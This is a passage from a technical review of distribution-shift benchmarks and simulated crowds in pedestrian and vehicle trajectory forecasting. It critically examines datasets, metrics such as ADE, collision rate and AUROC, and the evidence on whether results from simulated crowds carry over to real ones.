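$$\phi = \sum_i \big(\Delta x_i\, \Delta y_{i+1} - \Delta y_i\, \Delta x_{i+1}\big)$$

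The total is positive for a left turn and negative for a right turn, but each term grows with the square of the speed. With positions every 0.1 seconds, a 90-degree left turn scores about 1.6 at 10 m/s and about 0.4 at 5 m/s. The thresholds are 1 and −1, so the filter treats these two turns differently. As printed, it also removes every trajectory on one side of a threshold, including all straight driving. The resulting shift therefore involves speed and straight driving as well as turn direction.

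The speed experiment removes every trajectory whose top speed is above the median, which is about half the training data. A forecaster trained on the rest has no examples of fast driving, but it also has only about half as many examples overall. Training another forecaster on a random half of the full data would show how much of any rise in error comes from the smaller dataset.

De Vita and colleagues wanted to detect unfamiliar scenes, not measure forecast error. Their method splits the observed past in two, predicts the second half from the first, and uses the size of the resulting gradient as a warning score. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On Argoverse, the method reached 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds.

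De Vita and colleagues partly acknowledge that these results are less reliable than they look. They report that the Argoverse scores varied more between runs, and that unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. They blame unstable training after so many trajectories were removed. An AUROC above 70% is hard to reconcile with smaller gradients unless they reversed the direction of the score for this dataset, which nobody could do in advance for an unknown shift.

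### New cities and new weather

Their other test used a shift already present in the recordings. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides 600,000 driving scenes from six places, each with 5 seconds of past and 5 seconds to predict. The standard training set contains only Moscow scenes without rain or snow. The shifted test set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes scenes with rain or snow.

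The error of a simple recurrent forecaster, measured on the best of up to five predicted paths, rose 31%, from 0.829 metres on familiar scenes to 1.084 metres on shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. It rose only 17% on the shifted development set, which came from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. Roads, driving habits and weather all differ between these sets, so the figures don't show which of these differences made Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor harder.

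Malinin and colleagues supply tools for dividing the data differently, which would allow a better comparison. Testing on rainy scenes from Moscow would change the weather but not the city, and testing on dry scenes from Tel Aviv would do the reverse. Recordings can't cover every combination of city and weather, since it hardly ever snows in Tel Aviv, but a simulator can.

They also warn that the forecaster doesn't necessarily do badly on a shifted scene. For example, the simulated crowds with a separation distance of 0.4 metres count as unfamiliar, but an ordinary forecaster's error was no higher on them than on familiar crowds. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would therefore raise false alarms about prediction quality. On the Shifts data, De Vita and colleagues' method raised the AUROC from 56.8% to 71.0%, but this doesn't show how well the method's score predicts the forecaster's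 errors.

### Holding out the riskiest scenes

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) ranked scenes by risk and kept the riskiest out of training. They scored about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset using measures such as acceleration and time to collision. Because a careful driver can make a dangerous scene look safe, they also scored a hypothetical version in which one road user continues along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. A scene where someone brakes just in time can therefore get a high score. They used the hypothetical paths only to choose scenes, and the forecaster still has to predict the recorded paths.

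They held out the 20% of scenes with the highest scores and compared this split with a uniform random split and with a split by road shape and similar features. The table shows how the results changed from familiar to held-out scenes. MTR was one of the best forecasters of the time. Its ADE is for the best of several predictions. The collision rate is how many other road users' recorded paths a given path hits, on average.

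| Split | Collision rate of recorded paths | Collision rate of MTR | ADE of MTR (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Road shape | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Safety score | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

In the safety split, MTR's collision rate more than doubles while its ADE hardly changes, so an evaluation based on ADE alone would have missed the problem. But the recorded paths also "collide" more than three times as often in the held-out scenes, probably because road users there pass so close together that their tracks overlap. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore have a higher collision rate in those scenes. Subtracting the recorded rate leaves an excess of 0.039 on familiar scenes and 0.083 on held-out ones, so MTR produces more false collisions in risky scenes. The subtraction doesn't show whether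 this is because the scenes are unfamiliar or because they are difficult.

### One recipe for several shifts

In ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues generalised this approach using two functions that can be replaced independently. A characterisation function $c$ describes each scene, for instance with a single number, and a splitting function $f$ uses that description to assign the scene to the training or test set. The researchers applied this method to about 45,000 Waymo scenes and built three benchmarks.

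- EgoSafeShift gives each scene a safety score from the viewpoint of the self-driving car and holds out the top 15%.
- BackgroundAgents, described earlier, holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, whom human labellers considered irrelevant, and deletes them.
- Environments converts each road map into a graph and sorts the graphs into ten clusters by shape. It holds out the clusters that are most clearly separated from the rest, which turn out to be mostly long, straight corridors.

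They trained four forecasters on each benchmark, along with a naive model whose only input is the self-driving car's past motion. The next table shows how much the final displacement error (best of six predictions) and the collision rate changed from familiar to held-out scenes.

| Split | Final error, mean of all five models | Final error, naive model | Collision rate, mean of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
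| Uniform | +0.6% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +12.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +3.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −4.6% | −5.4% |

The uniform split shows that a new sample of similar scenes makes almost no difference, so the larger changes come from how the other splits select or alter scenes. In Environments, the naive model's error fell on the held-out roads, which suggests that they are easier to predict, but the errors of the other four forecasters rose by 8% to 37%. Greater difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, which makes this the best evidence in the study that unfamiliarity itself makes forecasts worse.

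Deleting road users in BackgroundAgents leaves fewer to hit, so the fall in collisions doesn't mean that the forecasters became safer. Even the naive model's collision rate fell by 12%, although it takes no other road users as input.

The test scenes in BackgroundAgents are crowded scenes with all background traffic deleted, while the training scenes keep theirs. Both sets have about the same number of relevant road users per scene. The appendix describes the test scenes as densely populated with irrelevant road users, which is true only before the deletion.

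### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues combine their results into two scores. Both use the ratio of a reference model's error to the forecaster's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the forecaster did better than the reference. With $\rho_{\text{seen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{unseen}}$ for the ratios on familiar and held-out scenes, the score on one benchmark is

$$r = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}^{(m)} \; \rho_{\text{unseen}}^{(m)}}$$

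where $M$ is a set of five error measures, including final error and collision rate. For quality, the reference is the naive model on the same benchmark. For stability, it is the same forecaster trained and tested on the uniform split. The overall scores are averages over the three benchmarks.

MTR's final error on BackgroundAgents was 3.24 metres on familiar scenes and 3.93 on held-out ones. The naive model's errors were 11.36 and 12.76, so the quality ratios are 3.51 and 3.25, with a geometric mean of 3.38. With the uniform split, MTR's error was 3.32 in both cases, so the stability ratios are 1.02 and 0.85, with a geometric mean of 0.93.

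MTR's published stability on this benchmark is higher, at 0.991, which looks like almost no loss. It is this high because the collision rate fell by 39% and contributes a value of 1.23 to the average. The other four measures average 0.93. Deleting road users that MTR might otherwise have hit therefore raises its stability score.

A stability score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a forecaster stayed accurate under the shift, either. If its error is 20% lower than the reference on familiar scenes and 25% higher on held-out ones, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.8 and the score is 1.

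Navarro and colleagues score quality and stability separately because a weak model can look stable when it has little accuracy to lose. Averaging the published benchmark scores gives the naive model a stability of 1.03, the highest of the five, although its predictions are by far the worst. Wayformer has the best quality but ranks only fourth in stability.

They trained each model once per benchmark and write that all the differences are therefore due to the shift. A single run can't show that, because another random seed might have given a different result. The comparison between familiar and held-out scenes is fairly reliable, since it uses the same trained model for both and four forecasters all got worse. Small differences between forecasters are less reliable. In Environments, Wayformer's final error rose by 8.0% and MTR's by 7.6%, but that gap isn't a reason to prefer MTR.

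The results for AutoBots also need checking, because its average error with the uniform split is almost as large as its final error (2.48 and 2.52 metres). For the other three forecasters, the average error is a little over a third of the final error. AutoBots has the largest rise in final error on every benchmark, and leaving it out lowers the mean rise in Environments from 13% to 7%.

### Implausible agents or uncontrolled scenes

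Navarro and colleagues prefer real recordings partly because they see a problem with adversarial tests, in which a program searches for movements by other road users that make a forecaster fail. The simulated road users may move implausibly, they argue, so researchers can learn little from a failure about the forecaster's real weaknesses. Stoler and colleagues raise a similar objection.

This is a strong argument against adversarial search. A search that rewards failure tends to find whatever is unrealistic in the simulator, such as a car that swerves in a way no driver would. The argument is weaker against the separation-distance tests, because the researcher fixes the setting before testing any forecaster, and the training and test crowds follow the same rule. ORCA's sudden turns are unnatural, but a forecaster trained on ORCA has plenty of them in its training data, so they can't easily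 explain why its error is flat at 0.4 metres and much higher at 0.6.

The same objection applies to BackgroundAgents, because its test scenes are edited recordings in which the remaining cars may still brake for road users who have been removed.

The case for simulation is that real scenes chosen for one property differ in many others. Navarro and colleagues state that re-splitting a dataset makes the induced shift "the only variation", but their own overlap figures contradict this. The test sets of BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift each contain 15% of the scenes. They share only 1% of their combined scenes, while two independent selections of that size would share about 8%. An overlap so far below chance means that scenes with many background road users tend to have low safety scores, so holding out one kind of scene also changes the mix of the other. Navarro and colleagues instead present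 the low overlap as a sign that the benchmarks test separate conditions.

A researcher could reduce this problem by pairing each held-out scene with a training scene that has similar speeds, traffic, roads and manoeuvres. But three levels for each of these four properties give 81 combinations, so the 6,750 or so scenes in a 15% test set would average 83 per combination. Many combinations would have far fewer, and the paired scenes could still differ in properties that nobody measured.

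The recipe would also work for pedestrians. The characterisation function could be the smallest gap between any two people in a scene, and the splitting function could hold out the 15% of scenes with the largest gaps. This would be the closest real counterpart to training on small separation distances and testing on large ones. But the gap depends on more than the distance people prefer to keep. Friends walk side by side, narrow pavements force strangers together, and people in a nearly empty square are far apart anyway. The held-out scenes would mostly be the emptiest ones, where people hardly need to avoid each other, so the forecaster's error might even fall.

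## Whether results in simulated crowds carry over to real ones

Simulated agents don't behave exactly like people, and this difference, called the sim-to-real gap, can make a simulated result misleading. How much it matters depends on the claim being made: that simulated paths look real, that the forecasters that do best in simulation also do best on recordings of real crowds, or that training on simulated crowds lowers the error on real ones. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if every simulated agent walked 20% too fast, the paths would look wrong, but the forecasters that do best on recordings might still do best in simulation.

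### Do the paths look real?

Kothari and colleagues used ORCA as a forecaster on the real scenes in TrajNet++ where people interact. They extended each person's observed path to set a goal, then used ORCA to generate the next 12 steps. They had chosen ORCA's settings to minimise displacement error on the real training scenes without causing any collisions. The table compares ORCA with older methods and with their own neural networks, with each method making a single prediction.

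| Method | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Force | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Kalman filter (ignores other people) | 0.87 | 1.69 |
| ORCA | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Neural network that ignores other people | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Neural networks that use other people's motion | 0.53 to 0.60 | 1.14 to 1.28 |

ORCA's error is 22% lower than the Kalman filter's but higher than that of a network with no information about neighbours. Its error may therefore come more from mispredicting goals and changes of speed than from mispredicting avoidance. For example, ORCA predicts that someone about to turn into a shop will walk straight on. Giving ORCA each person's true destination would show how much of the error comes from the guessed goals.

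Rahimi and colleagues report an ADE of 1.28 metres for ORCA on ETH-UCY, well above the 0.79 for straight-line extrapolation in the earlier comparison of old methods. They describe ORCA's performance as very poor. Kothari and colleagues' lower figure comes from different scenes and from settings fitted to real data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Displacement error is a poor measure of realism. Suppose that when people meet head-on, half of them step 0.4 metres to the left and the other half step 0.4 metres to the right. A simulator that reproduces this habit by choosing sides at random is right half of the time and wrong by 0.8 metres otherwise, so its average error is 0.4 metres. A forecaster that predicts everyone will walk straight into each other has the same average error, although only the simulator's crowd looks real.

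Checking which situations a simulated crowd contains is also useful. The next table is based on Kothari and colleagues' counts for the TrajNet++ test sets. A scene can belong to more than one type of interaction.

| Type of scene | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 104 (3%) |
| Linear | 0 | 715 (23%) |
| Neither linear nor interacting | 0 | 651 (21%) |
| Interacting | 3,842 (100%) | 1,676 (53%) |
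| Interacting: following someone | 73 (2%) | 384 (12%) |
| Interacting: facing someone head-on | 632 (16%) | 480 (15%) |
| Interacting: walking in a group | 0 | 645 (21%) |
| Interacting: other | 3,142 (82%) | 551 (18%) |

The filters removed the static and linear scenes. The lack of groups matters more for separation distance. In 38% of the interacting real scenes, the person whose path the forecaster predicts has a companion alongside, on average within a metre. Two ORCA agents with discs of radius 0.3 metres and an added separation of 0.5 metres have to keep their centres at least 1.1 metres apart. If they started side by side at 0.7 metres, the rule would push them apart, whereas friends would keep walking side by side. A forecaster trained only on such agents could easily predict that friends will move apart.

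### Comparing whole crowds in a learned space

Lemonari, Charalambous and Chrysanthou (2026), in *Trajeform*, compare sets of paths without matching each simulated person to a real one. They trained a variational autoencoder on about 2,000 real paths from a church yard, a university campus, a shopping street and the area outside a hotel. Its encoder $E$ compresses a path into eight numbers $z$, and its decoder $D$ reconstructs the path from them. If $z$ encodes a real path and $z_s$ a simulated one, their score is

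$$\frac{\lVert z - z_s \rVert}{\lVert z - E(D(z)) \rVert}$$

The denominator measures how far the real path's encoding moves when the network reconstructs the path and encodes it again. A score below 1 counts as a behavioural match. To compare whole crowds, Lemonari and colleagues group the encodings into three clusters and average the score over the cluster centres.

RVO, the predecessor of ORCA, scored 2.73 with parameters set to match the real data. A simulator called CCP, with a hand-picked behaviour profile, scored 4.43. MPACT, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, infers a simulator's settings from real footage. It had the best score, 1.87, but even its crowd does not count as a match.

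RVO's main weakness seems to be in reproducing people's speeds. Lemonari and colleagues compared distributions of several features using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For speed, RVO's divergence from the real data was 0.246 and MPACT's was 0.037. Both had a divergence of 0.009 for how far people deviate from the direct route to their goal. However, these comparisons use paths that Trajeform's decoder generated from the encodings, not the simulators' raw output. A decoder trained on real paths may smooth away a simulator's sudden turns.

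The score depends on the network's quality as well as the simulator's. If the network were twice as bad at reconstructing real paths, the score's denominator would double and MPACT's 1.87 would become 0.93, which counts as a match. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean unrealistic behaviour. Real people who walked in single file in a laboratory fell outside the distribution the network had learned, because the training footage contained little walking of that kind.

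For style shifts, the larger problem is information missing from the network's input. Lemonari and colleagues rotate and mirror every path before encoding it, so a detour to the left gets the same encoding as one to the right. The encoder also gets no information about neighbours, so a half-metre detour is encoded the same way whether the person passed someone widely, passed someone closely, or passed nobody. The score therefore can't directly measure whether simulated people pass on the correct side or keep a realistic distance.

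Lemonari and colleagues also use the learned space to choose simulator settings. They draw encodings from the real distribution, find the nearest simulated path for each, and use the settings that produced it. In a second version, a small network predicts the settings from the encoding. In their plots, both versions cover the region occupied by real crowds better than random settings do. Their simulator has weights for goals, groups and points of interest, and its settings don't correspond to ORCA's. Their evaluation measures how closely paths resemble real ones, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster would learn more from the tuned crowds.

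### Do forecasters rank the same way?

Kothari and colleagues trained and tested 12 network designs on simulated scenes, then trained and tested the same designs on real ones. The designs differ only in how they process information about neighbours. The scores are from 2020 and 2021, so they don't show how well current forecasters perform, but the designs' rankings on simulated and real scenes can be compared directly.

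The displacement errors of the 12 designs are close together, so Kothari and colleagues emphasise the predicted-collision rate. This is the percentage of scenes in which the forecast path of the primary pedestrian collides with a neighbour's forecast path. For $M$ scenes, it can be written as

$$C = \frac{100}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_{j,k} \lVert \hat{y}^{(m)}_{0,k} - \hat{y}^{(m)}_{j,k} \rVert < c\Big]$$

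where $\hat{y}_{0,k}$ is the primary pedestrian's predicted position at step $k$, $\hat{y}_{j,k}$ is neighbour $j$'s, and $c$ is the distance that counts as a collision. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| How the design handles neighbours | Simulated, % (rank) | Real, % (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Velocities, concatenated, with memory | 0.6 (1) | 6.8 (3) |
| Positions, with memory, weighted by attention | 0.8 (2) | 9.0 (7) |
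| Velocities, concatenated | 1.3 (3) | 7.6 (6) |
| Network states on a grid | 2.2 (4.5) | 6.7 (2) |
| Velocities on a grid | 2.2 (4.5) | 5.4 (1) |
| Network states, weighted by attention | 3.7 (6) | 7.2 (5) |
| Network states, maximum taken | 6.4 (7) | 12.6 (9) |
| Velocities, weighted by attention | 8.1 (8) | 6.9 (4) |
| Positions on a grid | 11.7 (9) | 9.1 (8) |
| Velocities, summed, with memory | 13.8 (10) | 13.9 (12) |
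| Velocities, maximum taken | 14.3 (11) | 12.9 (10) |
| Neighbours ignored | 19.0 (12) | 13.6 (11) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $\delta_i$ for the difference between design $i$'s two ranks and $n$ for the number of designs, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 84.5}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.70$$

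With only 12 designs, the approximate 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.9. The rank correlation for ADE is higher, about 0.85, but rounding leaves many designs tied.

Most of the agreement between simulated and real results comes from separating good designs from bad ones. The six designs that did best in simulation average 7.1% predicted collisions on real scenes, and the other six average 11.5%. Among the best six, the rank correlation is about −0.35. Six designs are too few to conclude that the order tends to reverse, but there's no sign that it carries over. A simulated test like this could help a developer discard poor designs, but not choose among the good ones.

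The design that uses neighbours' positions, memory and attention changes rank the most. It had fewer predicted collisions than the velocity grid in simulation, 0.8% against 2.2%, but more on real scenes, 9.0% against 5.4%. Each real-scene rate varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kothari and colleagues attribute the design's higher collision rate on real scenes to its lack of relative velocities as input. In simulation, a network can calculate velocities from exact positions. If tracking real people adds an error of 5 centimetres to each position, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.4 seconds apart is off by about 0.18 m/s, roughly a seventh of walking speed.

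The networks also had every agent's goal direction on the simulated scenes but not on the real ones. The rise from 0.6% to 6.8% for the design that did best in simulation therefore combines at least two changes, less regular behaviour and less information. Training the 12 designs on simulated scenes without the goal direction would show how much of the rise, and of the change in ranking, comes from losing that input.

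One change to training reduced predicted collisions in both simulated and real scenes, but by much less in the real ones. Kothari and colleagues compared the usual practice of penalising errors on everyone in a scene with penalising only errors on the primary pedestrian. For the velocity grid, the change cut predicted collisions from 11.9% to 2.2% in simulation, a reduction of 82%, and from 7.4% to 5.4% on real scenes, a reduction of 27%. A developer who relied on simulation would have made the right choice but expected a reduction three times as large as the real one.

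Even a perfect correlation on this measure would be little evidence about style. When ORCA forecasts real scenes, its predicted-collision rate is zero because its settings had to avoid collisions, yet its ADE is higher than that of all 12 networks. A forecaster with the wrong local habit can also score zero. If it predicts that two people meeting head-on will both step to their own left, but both step to their right, the predicted paths don't touch each other, but the first person's predicted path runs into the second person's actual one. Kothari and colleagues separately measure collisions between a predicted path and the neighbours' true paths. On real scenes, this rate ranged only from 13.0% to 15.4% across the 12 networks.

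### Does simulated training data help?

Rahimi and colleagues trained the forecaster AutoBots on ETH-UCY in several ways. The simplest used only real data. Plain mixing filled half of each training batch with ORCA scenes and trained the forecaster to predict both halves. Their own method keeps the forecasting task real and uses simulated scenes only for the ranking penalty, which requires influential neighbours to change the network's internal features more than unimportant ones do:

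$$L = L_{\text{forecast}}^{\text{real}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ranking}}^{\text{simulated}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the ADE in metres, averaged over the five ETH-UCY scenes.

| Real training data used | Real only | Plain mixing | Ranking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100% | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

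A forecaster trained with the ranking penalty on a quarter of the real data is as accurate as one trained ordinarily on all of it. A small improvement is enough to achieve this, because cutting the data to a quarter raises the ordinary forecaster's error by only 0.022 metres. The penalty lowers the error by 0.023 to 0.026 metres at all three amounts of data, so on this benchmark it helps about equally at each, although Rahimi and colleagues present it as especially useful when real data are scarce.

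The improvement seems real but small. It appears in all five scenes, and the ranking penalty still beat plain mixing on average when training was repeated with three random seeds. The relative gain was largest at Hotel, where the ADE fell from 0.334 to 0.296 metres when all the real data were used. At Univ, the ranking penalty (0.539) did better than real data alone (0.550) but worse than plain mixing (0.527). Rahimi and colleagues suggest that Univ may be very similar to the ORCA crowds. ORCA's own forecasts don't support this, because their ADE at Univ was 1.29 metres, the second highest of the five scenes.

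### Why plain mixing may do so little

Plain mixing lowered the error by 0.010 metres with all the real data, but made almost no difference with half of it and brought no improvement with a quarter. You would normally expect extra training data to help most when real data is scarce. Rahimi and colleagues suspect that simulated and real people differ in "non-causal interaction styles, such as speed and curvature".

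Suppose three neighbours move an ORCA agent's path by 0.90, 0.20 and 0.01 metres, and real people make detours half as wide. The real effects would be 0.45, 0.10 and 0.005 metres. Plain mixing trains the forecaster to reproduce the simulated detours, which are too wide for real people. The ranking penalty uses only the order of the effects, which is the same in both crowds, so the forecaster can learn the width of the detours from the real recordings alone.

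This explanation fits the results, but Rahimi and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. The separation-distance dataset would allow a direct test. If style differences are the problem, plain mixing should help most when the simulated crowd keeps about as much distance as the real one, and help less as the simulated distance gets larger or smaller. The effect of the ranking penalty should depend much less on that distance. If plain mixing did equally badly at every distance, the cause would probably be something else, such as the missing groups.

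### Basketball players and a robot's view

Rahimi and colleagues repeated the experiment on recordings of basketball players going for a rebound. Training on real data alone gave an ADE of 0.562 metres, plain mixing gave a slightly worse 0.567, and the ranking penalty gave 0.544. They take the improvement as evidence that the method works beyond pedestrians. It is surprising that ORCA data helped here, since its agents always give way while basketball players deliberately block each other.

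The ranking penalty may teach something general that carries over to real crowds, such as paying attention to neighbours in proportion to their influence. Or it may work partly as a regulariser, an extra task that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, regardless of what the task teaches. The contrastive penalty helped less, with errors of 0.550 metres on basketball and 0.509 on ETH-UCY with all the real data. This is evidence against the regulariser explanation, because the contrastive penalty uses the same kind of simulated reruns but only distinguishes neighbours that matter from those that don't. A stricter control would be to shuffle the simulated effects among neighbours before applying the ranking penalty. If the shuffled version still lowered the error, that benefit couldn't come from knowledge about who influences whom.

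The penalty also improved a different forecaster, Multi-Transmotion, on JRDB, a dataset for robots that move among people. On one indoor and one outdoor scene held out for testing, it lowered the ADE from 0.379 to 0.342 metres with one prediction per person, and from 0.272 to 0.264 with five. The improvement is 10% with one prediction but only 3% with five, so part of the penalty's benefit may come from choosing better among futures that the forecaster could already produce.

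Simulated data can therefore help on real recordings, and how researchers use the data matters more than the quantity. But these experiments kept ORCA's behaviour fixed, so they don't show whether a forecaster that copes with several simulated styles also copes with several real ones.

### How much do real crowds differ in the distance they keep?

To relate the simulated shifts to real ones, you need to know how far apart people like to be and whether that distance differs between places. Psychologists define personal space as the minimum separation at which people feel comfortable. They often measure it without anyone walking, as in the screen-based comparison of Spain, Italy and Japan in *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*.

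Single-file experiments come closer to the simulated setting. Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, had groups of up to 34 people in India and Germany walk round a narrow loop without overtaking. They fitted a straight line to the distance $h$ between one person and the next at walking speed $v$:

$$h = a + b\,v$$

The intercept $a$ is the distance that remains when everyone has nearly stopped, which Chattaraj and colleagues interpret as minimum personal space. It was 0.22 metres in India and 0.36 metres in Germany, a statistically significant difference. People walking alone went equally fast in both countries.

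*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (Jelić, Appert-Rolland and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar experiment in France with up to 28 people, and a new fit to the German data. The last column of the table gives the distance at a slow walk, calculated from the fitted lines.

| Country | $a$ (m) | $b$ (s) | Distance at 0.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Germany | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
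| India | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The French group kept the most distance when nearly standing still, but the German group kept more above about 0.3 m/s. A single number such as ORCA's separation distance can't reproduce both results. A simulator would also need a setting for how the distance grows with speed.

It is hard to tell how much of this difference is national habit. The Indian group was all male while the German one was mixed, and in each country a small number of volunteers walked round the loop repeatedly. The significance test treats the 139 Indian and 170 German measurements as independent, although many came from the same people, so it overstates the certainty. However, a second Indian experiment in a loop twice as long gave 0.25 metres, close to the first result. Jelić and colleagues conclude that cultural effects are "rather weak" overall. *Experimental examination of the alleged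 influence of cultural differences* (2022) uses the same kind of experiment to compare China and Ghana and cites earlier ones in India, China and Palestine, so a broader comparison would be possible.

These distances don't convert into ORCA settings, because they are measured between people's centres and all three intercepts are smaller than the 0.6 metres that two discs of radius 0.3 metres need even with no added separation. People are narrower from front to back than from side to side, so they can queue more closely than discs can. Single-file walking also doesn't measure the gap people leave when passing each other, which is mostly sideways. Still, the intercepts differ by up to 0.23 metres, which is similar to the 0.1 to 0.3 metres by which the simulated extrapolation tests exceed the training range. If sideways distances vary by about as much, the size of the simulated shifts is reasonable.

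People within a population also differ in how much room they want. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports an earlier survey of 614 people in Croatia, who marked on a drawn scale how close another person could come before they felt uncomfortable. The average was 1.09 metres for strangers, with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.90 metres for acquaintances and 0.76 for close persons. If two populations each had the standard deviation for strangers and their averages differed by 0.14 metres, like the Indian and German intercepts, a random person from the population with the larger average would want more room than a random person from the other only about 63% of the time. In the simulated dataset, every agent at 0.6 metres keeps more distance than every agent at 0.5. A real shift would be much less clear-cut, so information about the place would improve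 forecasts less than it does in simulation, and observations of the individual would matter more.

### Why existing recordings don't settle it

Recordings made in public places show people as they normally walk, but the distances between them depend on more than preference. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) finds that, in the ETH-UCY scenes, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is noticeably larger at ETH and Hotel than at Univ and Zara2. But the UCY scenes, which include Univ and Zara2, have about three times as many people on average as the ETH ones. Walking in groups also shortens the distance, because the nearest neighbour of someone in a group is usually a companion. In Kothari and colleagues' counts, 46% of the interacting test scenes at Zara2 involve a group, compared with 27% at ETH.

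Marpally and colleagues compared datasets by the smallest distance between any two people in a frame, averaged over frames. They note that this measure partly reflects density. In their own recordings, its standard deviation was 4.76 metres, far larger than the few tenths of a metre that a difference in habits might produce.

A better measure would be the smallest gap between two strangers who meet head-on with plenty of room on both sides. If this gap varies between encounters about as much as the Croatian answers do, detecting a difference of 0.1 metres between two places with 80% power would take about 130 independent, comparable encounters at each. TrajNet++ classifies 152 ETH test scenes and 317 Zara2 test scenes as head-on avoidance, but the number of usable encounters is probably much smaller, because its rule doesn't limit how far apart the two people are and several scenes can show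 the same encounter.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of the experiments above tests whether robustness to a simulated style shift predicts robustness to a measured real one. The TrajNet++ comparison is about accuracy on familiar data, and accuracy can carry over when robustness doesn't. For example, a change of style might raise forecaster A's error from 0.10 to 0.20 metres and forecaster B's from 0.12 to 0.16 in simulation, but raise A's from 0.50 to 0.56 and B's from 0.53 to 0.63 on real crowds. A is more accurate on familiar data in both settings, but B is more robust in simulation and A is more robust on real crowds.

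Rahimi and colleagues' results come closest to the missing test. The ranking penalty did best both on the simulated sets with denser crowds and a new layout and on ETH-UCY, but this agreement covers only one method. The simulated shifts changed the crowd but not the avoidance rule, and nobody measured which styles differ between the ETH-UCY scenes.

A proper test would need two real places with a measured difference in style, similar density and layout, and enough footage to train a reference model at each. With $G$ for a forecaster's error minus that of a reference model trained on the test environment, the two quantities to compare are

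$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = G(0.6\ \text{m}) - G(0.3\ \text{m}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{real}} = G(\text{new place}) - G(\text{training place})$$

The researcher would calculate both for many forecasters, training each one separately on simulated and on real data, and correlate the two rankings. With 12 forecasters, the correlation would be as uncertain as in the TrajNet++ comparison. With 30, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85.

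Passing side may be a better style to start with than separation distance. Marpally and colleagues have already measured it in several countries, though at sites that also differ in other ways, so only the simulated dataset is missing. For separation distance, a simulated dataset exists but doesn't include real measurements. Adding a side preference to a simulator is probably much less work than measuring how much room strangers leave each other in two comparable squares.
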